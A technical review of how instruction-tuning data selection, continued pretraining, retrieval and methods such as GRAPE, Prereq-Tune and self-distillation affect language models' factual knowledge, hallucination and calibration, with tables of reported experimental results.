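*The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) introduces GRAPE, a method that collects several answers to each instruction, usually from different language models, keeps the one with the highest probability under the base model, and then fine-tunes as usual. Zhang, Dai and Peng argue that pretraining covers far more text than SFT, so training on answers far from what the base model would write risks damaging abilities it already has.

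This conflicts with IFD less than it seems to, because IFD selects which instructions to train on, while GRAPE selects which answer to pair with each. A developer could keep the hard instructions and then choose the most likely answer to each one. An answer can also be fairly likely and still have a high IFD. The coronavirus text has the highest score in the table of examples, but its tokens have a typical probability of about 0.5, compared with 0.04 for the poem.

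In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled the training data of two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and found about 350,000 instructions with at least two different answers. The table gives each fine-tuned model's average score on tests of programming, mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and chat. The published results label the first column "Highest", but it appears to show the model trained on the least likely answers.

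| Base model | Least likely answers | Random answers | Likeliest answers (GRAPE) | All 1.58 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 33.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 26.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

Compared with randomly selected answers, GRAPE raised scores by 4.0 to 4.6 points on a mathematics test but by only 0.2 to 1.4 points on MMLU. Much of its advantage may therefore come from solutions written in a style the base model can follow, and little from facts.

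Answers can also match the model too closely. When Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained on answers sampled from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, the average score on reasoning tests fell from 36.8 to 29.4 for Llama 3.1 8B and also fell for two other models. They attribute the drop to less variety among the solutions.

GRAPE could also reinforce mistakes. In a separate experiment on reasoning problems, the researchers checked the final answers before choosing among them, but they added no such filter to the Tülu and OLMo data. Qwen3 4B consistently put dark matter at 27% of all matter. If two candidate answers for it differed only in that one gave 27% and the other the correct 85%, GRAPE would choose the wrong one.

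### When a difficult example is unfamiliar

High perplexity can come from a missing fact, a choice between valid next steps, or an unusual layout. The table gives invented token probabilities for one example of each.

| Target | Does it contain a fact the model lacks? | Token probabilities | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence giving a rare birth date | Yes | Nine tokens at 0.95, the year at 0.01 | 0.51 | 1.7 |
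| A long proof from well-known theorems | No | 140 tokens at 0.95, 60 at 0.2 | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| A well-known capital in an odd format | No | Seven tokens at 0.95, three at 0.05 | 0.93 | 2.5 |

The birth date and the proof have almost the same perplexity, and the example with the highest perplexity contains only familiar facts. The unfamiliar year has little effect on the birth date's perplexity because it is averaged with nine easy words. If the target were only the year, its perplexity would be 100. Deleting the high-perplexity examples could therefore remove the familiar capital and keep the unfamiliar date.

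IFD handles the odd format better if the instruction describes the format, because seeing the instruction then sharply lowers the loss. Whether IFD selects the birth date depends on the rest of the dataset. Suppose the bare year 1874 has a probability of 0.01 with the question and 0.001 without it. The ratio of losses is 4.6/6.9, or 0.67. For a date the model knows, with a probability of 0.95 given the question, the ratio is about 0.01. In a set of short factual questions, selecting the highest IFD scores would therefore keep the examples that Gekhman and colleagues would delete. In a general instruction set such as Alpaca, the coronavirus text scores 0.91 and would be selected ahead of both dates, although the base model probably knows most of its content.

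*Superfiltering* (Li et al., 2024) provides some evidence that, on general instruction data, IFD mostly reflects things other than stored facts. The paper computed the scores with GPT-2, a model more than fifty times smaller than Llama 2 7B, and found rank correlations of 0.68 to 0.80 between the two models' scores on three datasets. GPT-2 has surely stored far fewer facts, so the rankings should differ more if the scores depended mainly on stored facts. Some of the agreement could still come from facts that neither model has learned well. The models' highest-scoring 5% of examples also overlapped by only 24% to 42%, and selecting data with Llama's own scores produced a better fine-tuned model than selecting it with GPT-2's.

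### Hallucination and calibration after selection

There is little evidence on how IFD selection affects hallucination, and it is mixed. Si and colleagues used IFD as a baseline for NOVA, their familiarity filter, and measured the factual precision of biographies written by Llama 3 8B. Precision was 42.4% after training on all of Alpaca, and 48.1%, 43.2% and 42.2% after training on the 5%, 10% and 15% of examples with the highest IFD. On LongFact, the IFD subsets gave precision between 82.7% and 83.9%, compared with 83.1% for the full data.

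The 5% result could mean that difficult examples reduce hallucination, or that the model changed less because it received fewer updates. With the same number of passes, a model trained on 5% of the data gets a twentieth of the updates. Precision fell as the selected set grew, which fits the second explanation but also fits a real benefit confined to the highest-scoring examples. Si and colleagues did not include a random 5% for comparison, which would help to separate the two.

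With the OpenHermes 2.5 instruction set, three base models scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, by 1.2 to 1.7 points, when trained on answers selected by GRAPE than on randomly selected ones. The score is the share of probability that a model gives to the true answers on a list, so it uses token probabilities, but it doesn't compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are right.

No published study seems to have measured calibration after selection by perplexity, IFD or GRAPE. Selecting high-perplexity examples should worsen calibration if unfamiliar facts teach a model to guess, but improve it if familiar examples cause overconfidence, as Wang and colleagues hold. Both predictions assume that high-perplexity examples contain unfamiliar facts, which is most likely when the answers are short and factual.

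| Selection rule | If unfamiliar facts teach guessing | If familiar examples cause overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest perplexity | More false statements, made without hedging | Lower ECE |
| Highest IFD, short factual questions | More false statements, made without hedging | Lower ECE |
| Highest IFD, general instructions | Little change | Little change |
| Likeliest answer (GRAPE) | Fewer false statements | Higher ECE |

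The ten-point fall on TruthfulQA after high-loss selection and GRAPE's small gains on the same benchmark are consistent with the middle column. They are not evidence against the right-hand column, because a model can make fewer false statements and still give its remaining errors too much probability.

A fair test would have to keep the number of examples and training passes the same, because *Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that both affect how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 a random one, the score fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. The models that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on equal 5% subsets would suit such a test. They had already answered MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so the probabilities of the answer options would be enough to compute ECE for each subset.

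## The case for teaching new facts by continued pretraining or retrieval

Deleting, editing out or masking unfamiliar facts doesn't help a developer whose assistant must know this year's products or a medical guideline published after pretraining ended. Becker and colleagues argue that SFT is a poor way to supply such facts, because a model needs a lot of evidence to learn a fact reliably and the SFT stage is small. They recommend retrieval or continued pretraining instead, which leaves SFT to teach the model how to answer.

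### How continued pretraining differs from SFT

In continued pretraining, the developer trains the base model on new documents. The loss is the same as in SFT, except that it counts every token of the document, while SFT usually counts only the tokens of the answer. A model that trains on an article about the minor painter learns that "1874" follows "she was born in", but it doesn't practise answering a user's question about someone it has never heard of. Documents should therefore do less harm than question-and-answer pairs if unfamiliar facts do harm by teaching a model to guess. They have no such advantage if the harm comes from new facts overwriting old ones, since the loss on "1874" can be just as large.

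The amount of text also differs. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier projects that adapted models to fields such as medicine, law and programming, using between 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. A corpus of that size states an important fact in many different wordings, while a company's manuals may state such a fact only once.

### Why a fact needs many restatements

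Training on the sentence "Ron Konopka was a geneticist" raises the probability of "geneticist" after those particular words. A model can memorise the sentence and still be unable to answer a user who asks in other words what Konopka did for a living. Models trained on "A is B" also often fail to learn "B is A". Yang and colleagues estimate that a model needs hundreds to thousands of different statements of each fact to learn it.

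Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested the effect of restating facts in the training text on three seven-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 wrote 910 four-option questions from Wikipedia passages about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. The researchers trained each model on the passages, with and without ten paraphrases of each, and compared the results with retrieval, which puts relevant passages in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on the questions.

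| Model | Before training | Trained on the passages | Trained with paraphrases | Untrained, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.3% | 21.9% | 39.2% | 58.5% |
| Orca 2 7B | 45.6% | 51.1% | 56.6% | 87.6% |

Accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models, but ten paraphrases closed only about a quarter of the gap between Mistral with and without retrieval. The test favours retrieval, because each question came from a passage in the searched collection. Still, the result only weakly supports Becker and colleagues, who cite this study when they recommend continued pretraining.

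Yang and colleagues used restatement on a much larger scale. They took 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and had GPT-4 Turbo list the people, places and concepts in each. The model then wrote passages on how pairs and triplets of these are related in the text, producing 455 million tokens, or 350 for every source token. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on this corpus for two passes, together with some general pretraining text, and then asked it 4,609 four-option questions about the source texts.

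| Version of Llama 3 8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.5% |
| Base model with retrieval | 60.4% |
| Trained on the synthetic corpus | 56.2% |
| Trained on the synthetic corpus, with retrieval | 62.6% |

Training on the original 1.3 million tokens lowered the model's accuracy, and training on simple rephrasings raised it much more slowly than training on the synthetic corpus did. The gain from the synthetic corpus can't just be knowledge copied from GPT-4, which answered 51.3% of the questions from memory, fewer than the trained 8B model did.

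To explain why rewriting helps when it adds no information, Yang and colleagues use a toy model. The source documents state a link from one entity to another with probability λ/V, where V is the number of entities. Training on the documents memorises exactly those links. Each synthetic passage then takes two entities at random. If a chain of stated links leads from the first to the second, the model also learns a direct link from the first to every other entity on the chain. For a large number of entities, the share of pairs it knows approaches

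(1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1))

With 100 entities and λ = 3, the documents state 3% of the links. Since ρ is about 0.06, the limit is about 88%. On this account, restatement can teach anything that follows from the documents by a chain of links, but nothing else.

Yang and colleagues also tested the division of labour that Becker and colleagues recommend. After continued pretraining, they gave the model ordinary instruction tuning and asked it to summarise the books from the title and author alone. They used GPT-4 to count the false claims and the important true ones. When the prompt asked for more detail, a model trained on the original text added false claims and few important true ones. The model trained on the synthetic corpus added more important true claims and only a few false ones, much like GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is fairly good evidence that SFT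 can draw on facts from an earlier stage without encouraging the model to make things up, though the test measured whether claims were true, not how confident the model was.

### Old facts and calibration after continued pretraining

Continued pretraining can damage a model. After training on the news passages, Llama 2 scored below the 25% it would get by guessing. Its accuracy with retrieval also fell from 58.5% to 32.6%, although the retrieved passage often contains the answer and the model mainly has to read it. The training therefore seems to have harmed the model's general ability. Even with paraphrases, training lowered all three models' accuracy with retrieval by five or six points.

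Yang and colleagues suspect that their run on the original books did similar damage, since heavy training on a narrow set of texts may weaken a model's general English. Their run on synthetic text improved accuracy with retrieval by two points, perhaps because the training data also included general text or because the passages were more varied.

These main experiments test models on the new documents and, for Ovadia and colleagues, on exam subjects related to the training text. They don't measure how many unrelated facts a model loses. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) measured this for SFT in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* and found that learning new facts lowered accuracy on facts the model had known by about 15 points.

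Neither study of continued pretraining reports ECE for its trained models, although Ovadia and colleagues scored every answer option by its probability, which provides most of the data needed to calculate it. There are reasons to expect some overconfidence. Their training loss dropped sharply with each new pass, a sign that the model was memorising the text. In a synthetic corpus, hundreds of passages may make the same claim, so the loss is lowest when the model is nearly certain of it. That certainty is appropriate if the claim is true, but if the model that wrote the corpus introduced an error and repeated it, the trained model would learn the error with the same confidence. Yang and colleagues checked a subset of the passages for a few books and found no false statements, but they expect more errors with harder material such as research papers.

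### Teaching the facts first, then removing them

Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, use a different order of training to stop SFT from teaching a model to guess. Their method, Prereq-Tune, uses two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added parameters:

1. The developer splits the SFT answers into single statements, paraphrases each one several times, and trains a "knowledge" adapter on them.
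2. With that adapter in place and frozen, the developer trains a "skill" adapter on the SFT examples. Every fact in the targets is now familiar.
3. The developer removes the knowledge adapter and deploys the base model with the skill adapter alone.

SFT minimises the loss of θ₀ + Δ_know + Δ_skill by changing only Δ_skill, and users get θ₀ + Δ_skill. The hope is that a model trained to answer from its stored knowledge will still do so after Δ_know, which holds the extra facts, is removed.

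This works even when the training facts are invented. For long answers, the researchers used fictional people and medical topics and wrote several versions of the facts about each. The target for the same prompt depended on which version was stored in the adapter, so the model could fit the targets only by using the stored facts. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, with factual precision in the first two columns and accuracy on short questions in the last.

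| Training | Biographies | Medical topics | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 32.7% | 69.9% | 46.4% |
| SFT on familiar examples only | 41.2% | 65.9% | 45.3% |
| SFT on the method's synthetic data, without the knowledge step | 15.4% | 64.4% | 45.0% |
| Prereq-Tune | 45.3% | 74.4% | 47.9% |

The third row is the best evidence for the method, because training on the same data without the first step gave less than half the precision of ordinary SFT on biographies. The full method gained precision over ordinary SFT without saying much less. Its average biography had 16.0 claims instead of 20.8, with roughly seven true claims in both cases. The improvement on short questions was only 1.5 points.

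Prereq-Tune in its standard form discards the new facts, so it doesn't help a developer who needs them. But Liu and colleagues (2024) also tried keeping the knowledge adapter. They trained two knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about the same fictional people. Mira Telka, for example, was an astrophysicist in one set and an architect in the other. The skill adapter had not been trained on these people or with these knowledge adapters. With either knowledge adapter plugged in, the model gave the matching answer about 95% of the time. So a developer might keep new facts in a replaceable adapter, though short questions about invented people are a much easier test than a company's documentation.

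The number of paraphrases also controls how familiar a fact becomes, so the researchers could create facts the model had only partly learned and pair them with "I think it might be ...". The trained model used such hedges, and refusals, more often for real subjects with fewer Wikipedia page views. The researchers did not compare the hedges with the share of right answers, so it is unknown whether the hedges are calibrated. A version that taught plain refusals was only slightly better than relabelling real questions, refusing 33.6% of the questions the model could answer, compared with 35.5%.

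### Retrieval and when to abstain

Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The developer divides the documents into passages and stores a list of numbers that encodes the meaning of each passage. When a user asks a question, the system finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and places those passages in the prompt. The developer can update a fact by replacing a document.

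Retrieval also removes the conflict between SFT targets and the model's knowledge. If the prompt contains a passage that dates the painter's birth to 1874, the model can copy the year instead of guessing it, so the loss on the year is small. This only works if the passage stays in the training prompt. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B wrote biographies using retrieved documents, then became less accurate when it was trained on those biographies without the documents.

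The remaining difficulty is how the model responds when the search returns the wrong passages. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 human-labelled examples. In Musique, a set of questions that each require several facts, 55.4% of contexts were insufficient.

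Adding retrieved text made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Some decline is expected, since retrieval is meant to help models answer more questions. But when the retrieved text was insufficient, the models often answered wrongly instead of abstaining.

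Refusing every question with insufficient context would fix this but lose many correct answers, since the best models still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from memory, and others from lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and abstained when the combined score fell below a threshold. This raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Training models to answer "I don't know" was less reliable, and the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

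These models date from 2024, but later studies of open models found related problems. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the Brier score, where lower is better and a constant confidence of 0.5 gives 0.25. They tested Llama on English questions and Qwen on Chinese ones, and excluded refusals from the scores.

| Confidence measure | Questions | No documents | Ten unhelpful documents | One helpful and nine unhelpful |
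|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among samples | English | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Agreement among samples | Chinese | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
| Stated confidence (one of four prompts) | English | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence (one of four prompts) | Chinese | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

One helpful document made agreement among samples a much better guide to correctness. Part of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right and nearly always certain gets a Brier score close to zero. With only unhelpful documents, the models became strongly overconfident by the agreement measure, and they also refused more questions that they could answer without documents. The extra refusals seem to contradict the fall in abstention that Joren and colleagues saw, but one study used ordinary search results and the other used sets chosen to contain no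 answer. In both studies, the documents changed the decision to answer in ways that did not match what the models could answer correctly.

Stated confidence is also poorly calibrated when models are given ordinary search results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models of seven or eight billion parameters three retrieved passages per question. Average ECE across four datasets ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. With two of the models, they then added two passages to one that contained the answer. Adding irrelevant passages raised average confidence. Passages supporting a wrong answer left confidence about the same but raised ECE by roughly a third.

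Their remedy is SFT on about 2,000 examples in which the model judges each passage, then answers and states its confidence. It shares only its name with Si and colleagues' filter. They report that this training improved ECE by 10.9% on the kind of question used in training and 8.0% on others. Under one of the rules for the training targets, the model relies on its own knowledge when passages conflict. This is reasonable for a question the model learned about in pretraining, but it favours the outdated answer for a medical guideline that has changed since then.

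A single wrong passage may be even harder to handle. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and hid the passage among four that don't contain the answer. Instructing small models to abstain in such cases did not work. The sufficiency check would not help either, because Joren and colleagues' definition counts a passage as sufficient even if the answer in it is false.

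### A workflow for new facts

Nobody seems to have tested the following sequence as a whole, but there is some evidence for each step:

1. Split the planned SFT answers and the new documents into claims, and test whether the base model can recall each one.
2. Put facts that change often, or that users need to check, into a searchable collection. Restate stable facts in many ways for continued pretraining, mixed with general text.
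3. Test the claims again on the resulting model, and move those that still fail to the searchable collection.
4. Write SFT answers from memory using only claims that the new model recalls. Where an answer needs a fact from the collection, include the passage in the prompt.
5. Add prompts whose passages don't contain the answer. The target is the answer if the model can recall it, and otherwise a statement that the documents don't say.

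The second test matters because continued pretraining leaves many facts unlearned. If Llama 3 8B guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, its 56.2% accuracy on four-option questions means that it knew about 42% of the answers, up from 19% before continued pretraining. An SFT set built by treating every fact in the synthetic corpus as familiar would still contain many unfamiliar ones.

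The fifth step follows Zhou and colleagues, who trained models on prompts with helpful and unhelpful documents and set each target according to what the model knew and what the documents contained. This reduced refusals of answerable questions, whereas relabelling the model's failures with "I don't know" increased them. Better refusals did not always improve calibration or accuracy, so a developer would still need to measure ECE after each stage. Separate figures for old facts, newly taught facts and questions with insufficient passages would be the most useful, since an average could hide overconfidence in one of them.

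## Is the harm learned guessing or overwritten knowledge?

Keeping unfamiliar facts out of SFT makes sense if training a model to reproduce them teaches it to guess. But the updates that store a new fact may instead damage facts the model already had. In that case, a developer could keep all the data and limit how much training changes the model. Both causes may be at work, with guessing mostly harming answers to questions the model could never answer and overwriting harming answers it used to get right.

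### Lost answers in a controlled experiment

Kaplan and colleagues recreated the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions about four kinds of fact: the country a place is in, capitals, the language of a work and the country a work comes from. They then tested it on other HighlyKnown questions of the same kinds, so a fall in accuracy means the model gets questions wrong that it used to answer reliably.

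In the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out questions reached 93%. Accuracy then fell about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. A model trained only on the HighlyKnown examples stayed near 96%. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B followed the same pattern and ended 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts.

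Accuracy fell more on facts that the model recalled less reliably. On MaybeKnown questions, it fell from about 64% to 43%. But on WeaklyKnown questions, training only on HighlyKnown examples cut accuracy from about 16% to 5%, while training on the mixture left it at 14%. The development data had fewer than 200 such questions, so the difference is perhaps 20 answers, but it is another reason to be careful with filters that keep only the most familiar examples.

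### Freezing and self-distillation

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which seems to store many facts. Kaplan and colleagues updated one part and froze the other. They also tried self-distillation, which updates all the weights but penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself. The table gives accuracy after training.

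| Training | New facts | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Update everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Update feed-forward parts only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Update attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Update everything, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Update everything, known examples only | – | 95.8% |

Attention-only training preserved the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. Updating only some of the feed-forward parameters gave results in between. One run learned 24% of the new facts and kept 88% of the held-out facts. The paper's results show that training the whole attention block prevents forgetting, contrary to a claim in its appendix.

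Freezing suits a developer who wants a model to learn a style of answering but no new facts. Freezing could still teach the model to guess, because a model that can't store the unfamiliar answers can lower its loss on them only by guessing blindly. Kaplan and colleagues did not test the frozen model on questions whose answers it had never known.

For self-distillation, they trained the model for one pass on the known examples, saved a copy, and continued on all the data with this loss:

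L = −ln p(target) + λ · KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the model's distribution over the next token and q is the copy's. The KL divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. Held-out accuracy ended only about two points below its peak.

The penalty still allows the model to learn new facts. With λ = 1, the value Kaplan and colleagues used, the loss is lowest when p is the average of the copy's distribution and one that puts all the probability on the target. If the copy gives the right answer a probability of 0.01, the model settles at 0.505, which makes that answer the most likely one. Their version also rescales the probabilities, so the value could be as high as about 0.63. Either way, the model can state the new fact while giving it only moderate token probability. The penalty works like label smoothing, except that the remaining probability goes to answers the copy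 found plausible. It could therefore affect calibration, but Kaplan and colleagues measured only accuracy.

Methods that limit changes to the weights did much worse. Kaplan and colleagues tried LoRA, weight decay, a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy's weights, and a version of that penalty that protects the most important weights. The best setting of each left held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. Strengthening this last penalty raised accuracy to 87%, but the model then learned only 44% of the new facts.

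### The test with invented cities

To find out why new facts displace old ones, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model which countries some made-up places are in. Some had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and countries were otherwise alike, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases.

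With a million city-like names, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. This is strong evidence against the idea that the model runs out of capacity, since it stored a million facts about random identifiers with little loss of accuracy. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or codes barely changed the drops in accuracy.

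The researchers then replaced one or two tokens of the city-like names with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured each kind of name's similarity to real cities as the cosine between the base model's internal vectors for the two. After training on 10,000 facts of each kind, the loss was greater for the kinds of names more similar to real cities.

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out places |
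|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues argue that guessing can't easily explain this, because the model practised answering unknown questions equally often in every run. But a model can tell a code from a city name, so it could learn to guess about codes without guessing about Milan. The more an invented name resembles a real one, the more the guessing should carry over to real names. The graded effect therefore fits both explanations.

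Changes inside the model are clearer evidence of overwriting. The internal vectors of held-out places moved by about 5% in the first pass, whatever the names. This shift then grew to about 11% when the new names were city-like, but stayed near 5% with identifiers or with self-distillation. When the distance between old and new weights was penalised, accuracy fell by around 10 points.

### The associative-memory account

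Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model as a store of pairs. Each subject x has a key k_x, the vector the model computes for it, and each answer y has an output direction u_y. The store W adds up the known facts, and the model scores an answer by looking up the key:

W = Σ u_answer · k_subjectᵀ

score of y for x = u_yᵀ · W · k_x

If all keys were at right angles, each question would retrieve only its own fact. Similar names have overlapping keys, so a lookup also picks up part of other facts. A training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the score of any answer y for Milan by

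η · u_yᵀ(u_Greece − ū) · ρ

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction, and ρ is the overlap between the keys of Bergadena and Milan. The step pushes Milan towards Greece in proportion to ρ. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once another country's score overtakes Italy's. Over many new facts, the chance of forgetting is roughly

P(forget) ≈ g( m / (η · √(S/d)) ), with S = Σ ρ²

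Here m is the lead that the right answer had before fine-tuning, d is the number of dimensions in the vectors, and g is a decreasing function. Forgetting should rise with the number of new facts, their overlap and the learning rate, and fall with the lead. The heavier losses on MaybeKnown facts fit this prediction if their right answers had smaller leads.

The formula ranks the four kinds of name in the right order when the number of new facts is fixed, but it does less well when the number changes. With the measured similarities as ρ, S is about 200,000 for a million random identifiers (1,000,000 × 0.45²) and about 5,000 for 10,000 city-like names. The formula therefore predicts more damage from the identifiers, but they caused a loss of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the city-like names. To fit these results, the overlap that matters would have to be less than a tenth as large for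 identifiers as for city-like names, which is far from the measured similarities of 0.45 and 0.71.

The derivation also assumes that keys stay fixed and that no two new facts share an answer, but the researchers saw keys move, and many invented places shared a country. Kaplan and colleagues call the account qualitative and claim only that it predicts orderings.

### From single facts to instruction data

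Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15,000 Alpaca examples, in which facts appear inside ordinary instructions and answers. They measured held-out accuracy on 229 HighlyKnown questions drawn from facts in that dataset. The AlpacaEval score is the model's win rate against reference answers on 200 instructions, counting each tie as half a win.

| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | AlpacaEval | Held-out known facts |
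|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

The gap between ordinary SFT and self-distillation is about 13 questions. Ordinary SFT reached 86.9% after its third pass, higher than any other run at any point, then dropped in the last two passes. Early stopping would therefore have avoided most of the loss here too, but self-distillation made the number of passes matter less.

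A penalty on the fine-tuning answers alone may not protect a model's general behaviour. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught three small instruction-tuned models new facts from technical documents or recent biomedical articles, using 9,600 question-and-answer pairs for each subject. Scores on four tests that require written answers fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores, computed from the probabilities of the answer options, fell by only 0.4. The median response to an instruction-following prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter to a friend in lowercase, one model wrote a single sentence beginning with a capital.

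These results look more like a change in how the model answers than a loss of knowledge. But they are weaker evidence against overwriting, because MMLU's exam questions have little to do with the new facts, so the overlap account predicts little damage to performance on them.

Shi and colleagues also tested where to apply a distillation penalty. Ordinary SFT lowered scores on five tests by an average of 28.1 points. Applying the penalty to the new answers reduced the loss to 20.6 points. Applying it to the original model's own responses to general instructions reduced the loss to 2.4 points, while the model learned about as many new facts. Their penalty had a quarter of the weight that Kaplan and colleagues used, and they did not measure held-out facts or calibration.

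### Facts that are stored but suppressed

A habit of guessing could also hide facts that a model still stores. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, analysed a transformer with a single attention layer. Its score for an answer combines what the subject suggests with what the wording of the question suggests:

score = a · (score from subject) + (1 − a) · (score from wording)

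The weight a is the attention on the subject, and the rest of the question gets 1 − a. Suppose "Milan" gives Italy a score of 6, and "in what country" gives the USA, a common answer, a score of 4. At a = 0.5, Italy wins 3 to 2. At a = 0.3, the USA wins 2.8 to 1.8, although the model has stored the right answer as firmly as before. If "Milan" gave Italy a score of 12, Italy would still win 3.6 to 2.8 at a = 0.3.

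Ghosal and colleagues define a fact's salience as the subject's score for the right answer. They prove that if a question's wording predicts the target better than its subject does, training on that fact reduces attention to the subject in every question with the same wording. Training on a well-stored fact increases that attention.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with questions about countries, sports and occupations. One training set covered popular subjects and the other obscure ones, but every answer in both was the USA, soccer or actor. The test used questions with other answers. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on popular subjects and 37.4% after training on obscure ones. The model trained on obscure subjects also paid less attention to the names in the test questions, as the theory predicts. The study did not measure calibration.

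Kaplan and colleagues found no harm from attention-only training, which seems to contradict this. But half of their training examples were HighlyKnown, and in Ghosal and colleagues' theory such examples restore attention to the subject. On real question sets, training on a random half of the data worked almost as well as training on the most popular half. Attention-only training on Unknown examples alone would better test the two accounts.

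Evidence for overwriting also comes from a much smaller model. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) trained a model with 44 million parameters on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on new people. It lost much of what it knew about the original people within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the old biographies into the new data reduced the final loss of knowledge but not the initial drop. Attention patterns hardly changed, and a small network without attention reproduced the main results. The researchers therefore attribute the forgetting to the feed-forward memories, which agrees with the freezing experiment.

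Zucchet and colleagues also found overconfidence during pretraining, as soon as their model learned facts about individuals. Without information about a person, a model can do no better than predict the overall frequency of each birthplace or employer. On people absent from its training data, their model had a higher loss than this baseline because it gave wrong answers too much probability. A base model may thus make confident guesses before any SFT. Self-distillation, which keeps a model close to its earlier predictions, could preserve this overconfidence.

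### How one new answer spreads

The wrong answers may help show what went wrong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) inserted one unusual text at a time into the training of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. After learning a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour of polluted water. The word spread much less to questions about other themes, such as jobs.

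The key word's probability before training best predicted how much it would spread to other questions, and it hardly spread when that probability was above about 0.001. Three exposures were enough to produce this pattern. Rewriting the text so that intermediate ideas led up to the surprising word cut the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other models. Discarding the largest 8% of parameter updates cut it by 96% in PaLM 2. The models still learned the new text with either remedy.

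These results fit a leak between related facts, but Sun and colleagues say the mechanism is unknown. A model that learned to answer colour questions with a recently rewarded colour would behave similarly. Sun and colleagues measured the probability of the inserted word, not whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### Separating the two causes

For lost answers to known questions, the evidence favours overwriting, at least when the training data include plenty of familiar examples. But Kaplan and colleagues tested only the kinds of question they had trained on, and Gekhman and colleagues also saw losses, though smaller ones, on unrelated kinds. Overwriting could explain those losses only if the overlap between subjects extended well beyond a shared type of name, so a general habit of guessing is a more natural explanation.

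The other gap is that Kaplan and colleagues counted only answers the model had lost. Overwriting doesn't explain the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues saw on questions the model never knew, and restricting the update doesn't teach a model to say "I don't know". A model trained with self-distillation alone may therefore keep its old knowledge and still guess.

Prereq-Tune can't show whether learned guessing or overwritten knowledge causes the harm, because putting the new facts in a removable adapter takes away both causes at once. A direct test would vary them separately. It could use invented people or places, since no base model could know anything about them.

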